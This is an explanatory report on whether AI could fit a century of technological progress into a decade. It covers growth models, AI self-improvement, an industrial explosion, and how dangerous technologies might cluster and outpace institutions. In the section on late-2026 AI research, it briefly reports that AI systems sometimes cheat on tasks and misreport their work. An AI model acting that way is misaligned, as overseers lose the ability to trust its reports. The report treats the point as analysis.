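# Could AI compress decades of invention into a few years, and would dangerous technologies then arrive together?

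## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of the world's scientific and engineering research, and their share is growing. If they came to do most of it, new technology might arrive far faster than it ever has. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the world could then see a "century in a decade", meaning as much technological progress in ten years as the past rate would give in a hundred.

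To convey the scale, they replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The first atomic bomb test then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the first Moon landing comes in mid-1929. People do not speed up, so for decision-makers it is as if the century had run at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The inventions of the twentieth century included both penicillin and the atomic bomb. The question is whether several dangerous technologies would arrive at nearly the same time if AI compressed a century of invention into a few years, and whether societies could cope.

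### Four claims

The worry combines four claims, which need separate names because people often argue for one and take the others as settled:

- Acceleration: AI speeds up research greatly.
- Reach: dangerous inventions lie within the range of that research.
- Clustering: those inventions arrive close together.
- Lag: institutions and defences do not keep up.

Someone can accept that AI would speed up research and still doubt that it would lead to particular dangerous technologies, because research cannot change what is physically possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In fact a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and no amount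 of research would make the battery version work. Some of the inventions that people fear today may also be physically impossible.

It also matters which fields speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the case for acceleration partly by pointing out that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress. But a century of progress made up largely of theorems and software might contain few new weapons, which weakens the case that acceleration would reach dangerous technologies.

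One can also accept reach but reject clustering, because a field that needs only computers could get decades ahead of one that needs slow experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

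Even if dangerous technologies arrived together, protection against them would not necessarily lag behind. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024) sets out a similar chain of premises, from AI's effect on dangerous technologies to a risk to humanity's survival, and lists the reply that if AI supplies general intellectual labour, it should speed up protection too. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further, arguing that a civilisation that discovered every possible technology at once would be safe because it would also have all the defences, and that only certain orders of discovery are dangerous.

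The argument depends on every claim being true, so someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance. But some danger would remain even if one claim were false. A single engineered plague would be a catastrophe without any other invention, so even if dangerous technologies did not arrive together, such threats would still have to be handled one at a time. AI Impacts also notes that AI could widen access to dangerous technologies that already exist, which would require no new inventions.

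### The technologies at issue

In this report, a destabilizing technology is an invention that makes catastrophe more likely or larger in scale, or upsets the balance of power, until society adapts to it. It need not be a weapon. A highly effective missile shield, for example, could take away a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability) and so tempt either side to strike first.

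Three families of technology recur in the debate. New weapons of mass destruction include engineered pathogens, swarms of small lethal drones and much larger nuclear arsenals, and cyberattacks raise many of the same questions. Some of these would enable small groups to kill on a mass scale, while others would mainly change what states dare to do to each other.

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by guiding molecules into place so that every atom is where the design specifies. Living cells do something similar when they assemble proteins, but a general-purpose machine that could, in principle, make both medicines and weapons is still only a proposal.

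Space resources are the sunlight, metals and other materials beyond Earth. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A country or company that claimed these resources first might turn a brief technological lead into a lasting one without attacking anyone.

People in this debate also distinguish three "explosions". An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across many fields. It would follow if research effort grew fast enough. Research effort is the total useful research done by people and AI systems, measured in equivalent human researchers. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once robots and AI can build more factories and robots with little human labour. The distinction matters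 for the technologies above because a new pathogen might need only a design and a laboratory, while a vastly larger nuclear arsenal or an industry among the asteroids would also need the factories.

### Attack, defence and the value of time

Whether speed is dangerous depends first on the offence–defence balance, which is how much money and effort a successful attack takes compared with preventing or surviving one. With graffiti, for example, the balance favours the attacker, because spraying a wall takes a cheap can of paint and a minute, while cleaning the brickwork takes an afternoon.

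A vulnerable window is the time between a threat becoming usable and an adequate defence being in place. For example, someone who loses house keys with the address attached is exposed from when a stranger picks them up until a locksmith changes the lock. Bostrom writes of technological vulnerabilities "opening and closing", and adds that some might never close if no protective technology is possible.

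Faster research can lengthen or shorten such a window. As an invented example of lengthening, suppose a weapon needs 20 years of research, and its defence, begun at the same time, needs 15 years of research and then 5 years of manufacture and distribution. At the ordinary pace, the defence is ready just in time. If research on both becomes ten times faster but manufacture and distribution still take 5 years, the weapon arrives after 2 years and the defence after 6.5, which opens a window of 4.5 years.

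But suppose the defence needed 60 years of research. The world would be exposed for 45 years at the ordinary pace, and for only 9 with faster research. Faster research does harm when defenders needed their head start for the slow, physical part of their work, but it helps when the defence was still many years of research away. Much of the disagreement over lag is about which case is more common.

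Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) draws another distinction that bears on speed, between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a given condition, such as living with nuclear arsenals. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, largely regardless of how long it takes. Carrying a piano down a staircase is dangerous, but waiting a year at the top adds nothing to the danger. Handing important decisions to a new and more capable kind of AI system would be a step risk.

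Moving faster can reduce state risks. With a steady 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance is about 63 percent over a century and just under 10 percent over a decade. A civilisation that passed through the same dangerous stretch of technology in a tenth of the time would be far safer, provided that the yearly risk stayed the same. If the rush raised the yearly risk tenfold, to 10 percent, the risk over the decade would be about 65 percent and the advantage would be gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk significantly, and for many years. Whether speed would still reduce the total risk depends on the size of that increase, which they do not give. Speed does not reduce step risks, and it makes them worse if haste cuts into preparation.

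### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion in a famous paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later quoted the paragraph at the start of a long study of what he called cognitive reinvestment, in which he asks how much further intelligence each gain in intelligence makes possible. Good's paragraph is about acceleration, and the danger he raises there is a machine that escapes control. He does not mention plagues or new weapons there.

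In *Space and Advanced Technology*, an article for a society of space enthusiasts, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (1984) predicted that automated engineering would reach a turning point within five to ten years, the time it took to develop one generation of space hardware, and would then multiply the pace of design. He expected it to hasten, at about the same time, the development of molecular machines that could build with atomic precision. The date of large-scale space settlement might therefore depend more on AI and biochemistry than on rockets. This is an early argument for clustering from a common cause, in which one advance, automated design, sets off the others.

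In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he also warned that states could use AI or molecular machines to achieve "sudden, destabilizing breakthroughs". One reason was what he called design-ahead. Engineers could design weapons in detail before anyone had the tools to make them, then build them as soon as the tools arrived.

Drexler also anticipated the objection that experiments take time. He answered that they would slow the machines less than one might expect, because atomically exact parts behave predictably and molecular equipment could run a million experiments at once. His answer assumes this equipment already exists, so it leaves open how quickly AI could produce the first such equipment.

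The book's most famous warning was about "gray goo", runaway self-replicating machines that would consume the living world. Drexler later played this down. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported his argument that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. That makes such an accident less of a worry, but it does not address the concern about weapons that states build on purpose.

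In a 2002 paper, Bostrom grouped such dangers as existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently and severely limit its prospects. He expected destructive nanomachines to be easier to build than a defence against them, so he foresaw a period of vulnerability. He also proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

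Bostrom's 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few of the many actors would cause destruction even if it ruined them too. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output lasting over a decade.

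Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis bears on reach and lag but doesn't depend on speed, since a black ball would be just as dangerous if it took a thousand years to draw.

*The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, identified the main risk from AI as states being destabilized, and possibly collapsing, when thousands of years of economic history pass in a couple of months. Two years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse combined the earlier ideas. They supported the case for acceleration with a model of economic growth, considered the dangerous technologies together, and argued that human deliberation and institutional timetables would not speed up to match. They also included developing defences early among the tasks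 ahead, so they do not claim that speed must end in disaster.

### The three main views, and AI research in late 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, and that its dangers would outpace ordinary institutions. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think the prospect is serious enough to call for urgent preparation, but they stress how uncertain the evidence is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect slower progress. They think the decisive bottlenecks are in testing, regulation and the habits of organisations. Bottlenecks are steps in research or deployment that AI cannot speed up much and that therefore limit the pace of the whole process. Others accept the fast pace but doubt that it adds to the danger. In *Existential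 Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that faster progress often lowers the total risk, because it shortens the time spent at each hazardous stage and makes societies rich enough to pay for safety, though they treat the risks of transitions separately. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also supports this view with its claim that dangerous technologies have many possible antidotes.

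By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the daily work of AI research. The best of them complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI finished with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The systems still sometimes cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. These measurements come from AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers, so chemistry, biology and engineering may not follow at the same pace.

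## The case that AI could fit a century of invention into a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its case that AI could fit a century of invention into a decade on two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the research effort contributed by AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year when the paper appeared in March 2025. As long as AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort grows at nearly the AI rate, and technological progress should speed up too.

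How much AI speeds up invention depends on how research effort turns into technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this relationship with an equation that economists apply to the history of innovation, so readers can check what follows from their assumptions and from different ones.

### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse get the 25-fold figure by multiplying two trends. The cost of running an AI model at a fixed level of ability was falling about tenfold a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. The computing hardware available to run models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If each copy costs a tenth as much and there is 2.5 times the hardware, 25 times as many copies can run.

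The figure counts extra copies but not possible gains in how smart each copy is. It also leaves out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Anthropic informally estimated these at a further threefold a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold. But the figure assumes that research keeps a constant share of all AI use, and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much.

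*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent estimates of how fast better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. They range from 2.5-fold a year for the basic training of the largest models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. MacAskill and Moorhouse had used threefold. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. None of these figures suggests that the 2025 estimate was wildly high.

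Growth in total research effort would speed up abruptly if AI's contribution grew 25-fold a year. The world has roughly ten million human researchers. If AI systems started by doing the work of 100,000 more, they would do the work of 2.5 million after a year, and total effort would have risen by about a quarter. It would rise nearly sixfold in the second year and more than twentyfold in the third.

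The hard part is building an AI system that can stand in for a human researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI research effort would probably match human effort within two decades, and might do so well within one. They conceded that benchmarks present well-defined problems with quick feedback, while real researchers choose between directions, coordinate with colleagues and wait days for results.

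If AI systems reached expert level, there would probably be enough hardware to run them in large numbers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, twice the number of human researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's systems do.

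### The growth equation

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory, in which progress comes from research but steady progress needs ever more of it:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. S is total research effort. The constant α sets the scale and cancels out in comparisons between two rates of progress. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

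The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If ten teams chase the same discovery, nine of them may add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundredfold rise in effort makes progress about 32 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. They set β at 2.4, so doubling the level of technology cuts a fixed research workforce's pace of progress to about a fifth.

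Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with productivity growth in the United States. β is an estimate for 1930 to 2015, but λ is closer to an assumption because the two kinds of diminishing returns are hard to tell apart in the data. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold while the pace of progress stayed roughly constant.

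With these values, research effort that grows 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. Over a century, that multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. Fitting a century of progress into a decade therefore requires the same 3.5-fold improvement in ten years, or average growth of roughly 12.5 percent a year.

To fit a century of invention into a decade, research must first speed up tenfold. Because some work is duplicated, that takes about 21.5 times as many researchers (10^(1/0.75)). To keep up that pace, research effort must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, because ideas get harder to find ten times as fast. Over ten years, that growth multiplies the workforce by about 29. Together, the two increases bring the research effort required by the end of the decade to about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 29).

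An instant jump to 21.5 times the workforce is artificial. If effort instead climbs steadily from today's level, the later years must make up for less progress in the early ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to roughly double each year, growing about a thousandfold over the decade.

They compare this requirement with two guesses about the ten years after AI effort matches human effort. The conservative guess assumes that training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity and that AI does not set off a runaway improvement in its own software. The aggressive guess drops both assumptions.

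| Total growth over ten years | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a model | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing available to run models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10^7 (10 million-fold) | 10^14 (100 trillion-fold) |

A later passage of the same paper gives the conservative figure as ten billion-fold. But the entries in the table multiply to ten million, and the paper's equation also uses that number, so that is the figure to use.

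A ten-million-fold rise over a decade is about fivefold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would raise the level of technology about 50-fold in that time, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the same equation in continuous time gives about 33-fold and 280 years, which makes little difference to the argument.

Progress would accelerate over the period. In the continuous solution, the first three years bring only about 20 years' worth of ordinary progress, the first five about 80, and the last five about 200. People would at first see something like a faster version of normal history, before the pace became extraordinary.

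The conservative case supplies about 10,000 times more research effort than the thousandfold increase needed to fit a century of invention into a decade, so the conclusion would hold even if the growth rates contained quite large errors. An error in the form of the equation could change the result much more.

### Laboratories and instruments

So far the equation treats research as pure thought. Real research also needs laboratories, instruments and people to handle them, and AI systems cannot copy those the way they copy themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a correction by splitting research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical inputs, P:

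S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The exponent 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. If physical inputs do not grow at all, a tenfold pace requires about 80 times the cognitive labour at the start, instead of 21.5 times. To hold that pace, cognitive labour must grow about 57 percent a year instead of 40. The initial increase and ten years of growth together multiply cognitive labour roughly 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative case.

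Even in the conservative case, with ten million times the cognitive labour and no extra laboratories, the corrected equation implies roughly 170 years' worth of progress in the decade.

This startling result follows from how the correction combines the two inputs. In this formula, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, although each further instrument takes more thought to replace. If some experiments are indispensable, past a certain point extra thinking would achieve almost nothing until the results came in. A labour share taken from today's laboratories, where researchers and equipment have grown roughly together, is a poor guide to what would happen if one grew ten-million-fold and the other stood still.

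MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant thought would make each experiment more useful, because it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing, designing and analysing the best ones. They add that AI systems could reanalyse old data and that simulations could replace some physical tests. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that experimental methods at their current rate would have needed 80 years to match AlphaFold's output from one year, although its predictions do not supply everything that an experiment would. They also suggest that people could move from desk work into laboratories, directed by AI systems, until robots took over there as well.

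AlphaFold is a good example of thought replacing experiment, but protein structure was a favourable case. AlphaFold's developers trained it on structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and other fields may not have such a stock of clean data.

### A formula with much smaller returns

A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains what may be the most serious challenge to its own estimate. It credits the economist Philip Trammell with the point, and offers this alternative:

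growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ (theta) is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. In the original equation, each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the pace of progress by about 5.6, whereas in this one it adds a fixed amount to the pace.

The reasoning is that some research tasks suit many workers at once, while others have to wait for an earlier result. A growing workforce will take on the first kind until hardly any remain, and after that more researchers have little to do but wait. (Trammell has since developed a fuller theory of bounded parallel research.)

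To compare the two formulas fairly, we scale them so that, in both, a 1 percent increase in effort from today's level yields about 0.75 percent faster progress. If we ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, ten million times the effort makes progress almost 180,000 times as fast under the original equation and about 13 times as fast under the logarithmic one. The latter means growth of 19.6 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent now.

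A thirteenfold pace would still exceed the tenfold pace needed to fit a century into a decade, but the effort reaches its ten-million-fold peak only at the end of the decade, so the pace does too. If effort grows by the same factor each year, the average pace over the decade is about seven times today's, which yields about 70 years of ordinary progress. That figure would be lower still because ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that under this formula the case for a tenfold acceleration "no longer seems clear".

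The historical record is not enough to tell which formula is more accurate. Research effort rose only about twentyfold in ninety years, and ideas became harder to find over the same period, so the effects of crowding and depletion are hard to separate. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, not against the rates that an intelligence explosion could produce. Using a constant λ for a ten-million-fold increase in research effort extends the curve far beyond any data.

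A strict limit on how much research can proceed in parallel would allow less progress than the logarithmic formula, which still permits unlimited progress from unlimited effort. But even under the formula, 70 years of invention in ten would be an unprecedented upheaval, so someone who prefers it has more reason to doubt the full century than to expect an ordinary decade.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

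Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a similar pace on different grounds in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, and likened them to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He predicted that such systems could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

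Amodei asked what would limit a very intelligent researcher, rather than using a growth equation. His list included the speed at which cells and animals grow, the shortage of good data, and the rules that govern experiments on people. He expected such a researcher to find ways around many of these limits over time. He also thought that most progress in biology comes from a relatively small number of discoveries, such as new tools for measuring or editing living things, and that with more talent, such discoveries could come much more often.

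His estimate about biology therefore comes from someone who trained in biophysics and who also runs a company that sells the technology. It is interesting partly because experiments in biology are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that medicine might lag while mathematics and computing advance quickly, whereas Amodei expects medicine itself to move ten times as fast. The two views would imply different mixes of inventions, even if the average pace were the same.

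### Whether AI could accelerate its own improvement

The conservative case assumes only that AI systems match human researchers and then continue to improve and multiply at a fraction of the recent rate. It does not require an intelligence explosion, but if AI research itself sped up, AI systems could match human researchers sooner and then improve and multiply much faster.

The mechanism is a feedback loop in software. Better AI systems find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, all on the same chips. This matters because new chip factories take years to build, while a company can use an improved algorithm almost immediately.

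Most inventions that help their own inventors do not set off an explosion of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier, but too slightly to make progress accelerate. AI progress could also slow down if one generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation improved its successor by only 50 percent, and the gains kept shrinking.

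In the article *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours frames the test as whether doubling research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. Chan and colleagues express the answer as a number, r, the returns to research effort. They use the same kind of equation as before, with the quality of AI software in place of the general level of technology, and r is λ divided by β.

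Once AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on its existing chips. The larger workforce speeds up progress according to λ, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down according to β. At the threshold, r = 1, the two exponents are equal, so the effects cancel and software keeps doubling at regular intervals. Each doubling takes less time than the last if λ is larger, but if β is larger, doublings take longer and longer and progress fades.

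For technology as a whole, the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use give an r of only about 0.3. The wider economy therefore looks far from this kind of runaway growth, and a software explosion is plausible only because research seems to yield much higher returns in software than in most fields.

Chan and colleagues take their figures from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Across the areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Software progress alone has recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, which would take roughly a year and a half, progress would be more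 than ten times as fast as at the start.

The calculation assumes that AI has already automated all AI research, that r stays constant, and that no shortage of computing power or data slows progress. The result is also sensitive to small changes in λ and β. If the gap between them were half as large, the same speed-up would take about 2.7 years.

The evidence for r is weaker than the central estimates suggest. The 90 percent ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, when duplicated work should make it less than double. One possible explanation is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias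 r upwards. However, most estimates also leave out the improvements that developers make after basic training, which could bias r downwards.

Experiments may also limit the loop, because AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Based on limited data, Chan and colleagues report that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at about even, and nothing published since justifies much more confidence either way.

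The loop in which AI speeds up AI research was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026, according to a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They measure AI ability on an index that combines many tests. Each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI tools help them. The effect has been growing, so they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

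They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become superb at optimising its own code, a task with quick and clear feedback, without becoming equally good at chemistry or engineering. Such a narrow intelligence explosion would not necessarily lead to a technology explosion.

### The industrial explosion

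New designs change little until someone builds them. In the past, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran out of people to operate them. An industrial explosion would remove that limit, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to cause one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate how fast automated industry could grow. A high-tech factory takes one to three years to build. If a set of automated factories could reproduce itself in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on making more factories, the total would double about every two and a half years. Robots alone might multiply faster. A $100,000 robot that worked around the clock might replace $250,000 of human labour a year at a running cost of $25,000, so it would earn back its price in under six months, and its owner could then buy another. Living things as complex as fruit flies can double their mass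 in less than a week, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as a hint of what physics permits, though they don't predict that industry would match it.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the American government's input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it made all its own inputs, including workers, and reinvested everything it produced. He found that output would double about once a year with the production methods of 2017, and in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

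The economy grows much more slowly today because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder's calculation doesn't rely on new inventions, so it doesn't depend on the growth equation or on r. But it requires AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and he thinks current systems are not close to that.

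It also describes an economy that has already built its robots. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity supply to double in about four years and again in another two. If the first doubling took four years and later ones took 20 months each, industry would be about 24 times its present size after a decade.

An industrial explosion could greatly speed up research by supplying the laboratories and instruments whose scarcity might otherwise hold it back. In the corrected equation, if physical inputs doubled every 20 months, they would eventually sustain about three times today's pace of progress, even with no growth in cognitive labour. More factories could also mean more chips and power stations, and so more AI systems.

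Robots are scarce for now. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, world production across all types of robot doubles about every three years. Makers of humanoid robots could raise output roughly thirtyfold, to about 500,000 a year, before they ran short of the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond, but output cannot rise far above its current trend until new factories open.

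## Why dangerous inventions would arrive together and outrun institutions

If AI fitted a century of invention into a decade, people would still have to decide what to do with each new technology. The tenfold replay of the past century in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how little time they would have. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months later. The whole of the Second World War takes about seven months. (The replay's 200 days from fission to the first bomb test should be about 240, since the actual dates were December 1938 and July 1945.)

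In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If the crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

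Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the deliberations. In his memoir, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), he wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". By his account, when news came on 27 October that a missile had brought down an American spy plane over Cuba, the president's advisers at first agreed almost unanimously to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The president held back and sent Khrushchev another letter, which his brother and an aide had drafted in 45 minutes (in the replay, they would have had four and a half). The next morning, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles.

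*Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces a long-lived heroic picture of Kennedy back to his own memoir, so the memoir is not a neutral source. A History News Network article reports that he mocked the idea of a blockade on 18 October, when the president was already leaning towards one, and argued a day later for facing the Soviet threat and eliminating it at once. This makes him a poor witness to his own role, but it supports his remark about time, since he was still pressing for a confrontation on the fourth day of the crisis. He also observed that most great crises leave time for debate, which might stop being true if the technology moved ten times as fast.

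### Uneven acceleration

Faster research causes trouble if people do not think faster and elections, treaties and construction still take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. For anyone still working at the old speed, the effect is the same as being slowed down. If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, only the dates would change. Kennedy's advisers, for example, would have done thirteen days' worth of thinking about the Cuban missile crisis in 31 hours.

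If research ran ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would span as much technological change as the years from 1985 to 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in that time research would advance as much as it now does in five months. Physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the United States used them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*. At ten times the pace, that interval would be about fourteen months.

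AI rules can already go out of date while officials are still working on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rules that apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computation when the models run, and such rules may not cover this.

Some knowledge also comes only with time. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a society learns about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because nobody can undo it. Waiting delays the benefits but lets society stop if it learns bad news. Suppose a new material causes an illness that takes 20 years to appear. At the ordinary pace, doctors would discover the harm after 20 years' worth of further inventions, but at ten times the pace they would discover it after 200 years'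 worth, many of them perhaps built on the same material. The argument applies only to dangers that people discover by waiting. According to the same paper, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because continued development taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

The same unevenness affects physical defences. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject each recipient. They expect less of a mismatch in cybersecurity, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems.

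### The two clocks of defence planning

The military has some of the slowest schedules of all. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, they argue that defence planning has relied on a country developing its defences at the same pace as science, which determines what its adversaries could build. Planners could order a submarine meant to serve until late in the century as long as they could roughly predict the science. They expect AI to make the two paces diverge.

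The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and is due to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If research elsewhere ran ten times as fast as it does today, an adversary could draw on 110 years' worth of new science during the 11 years it takes to build that submarine.

To show that AI has already made such forecasts wrong, Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who extrapolates progress in three fields that matter to defence.

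Predicting protein structure can help people make biological weapons and protect against them. The accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have reached AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2070s. But this estimate assumes progress would have continued at the same slow rate, and making a medicine or a weapon requires knowing much more than a protein's shape.

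Weather forecasting is used here as a proxy for the complex physical simulations used in weapons design. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, hardware alone would not have delivered that gain until 2045. This comparison ignores improvements in conventional software, and it measures calculation speed rather than progress in meteorology. Forecasters also have decades of daily observations to check a fast model against, while the designer of a new weapon may have very few.

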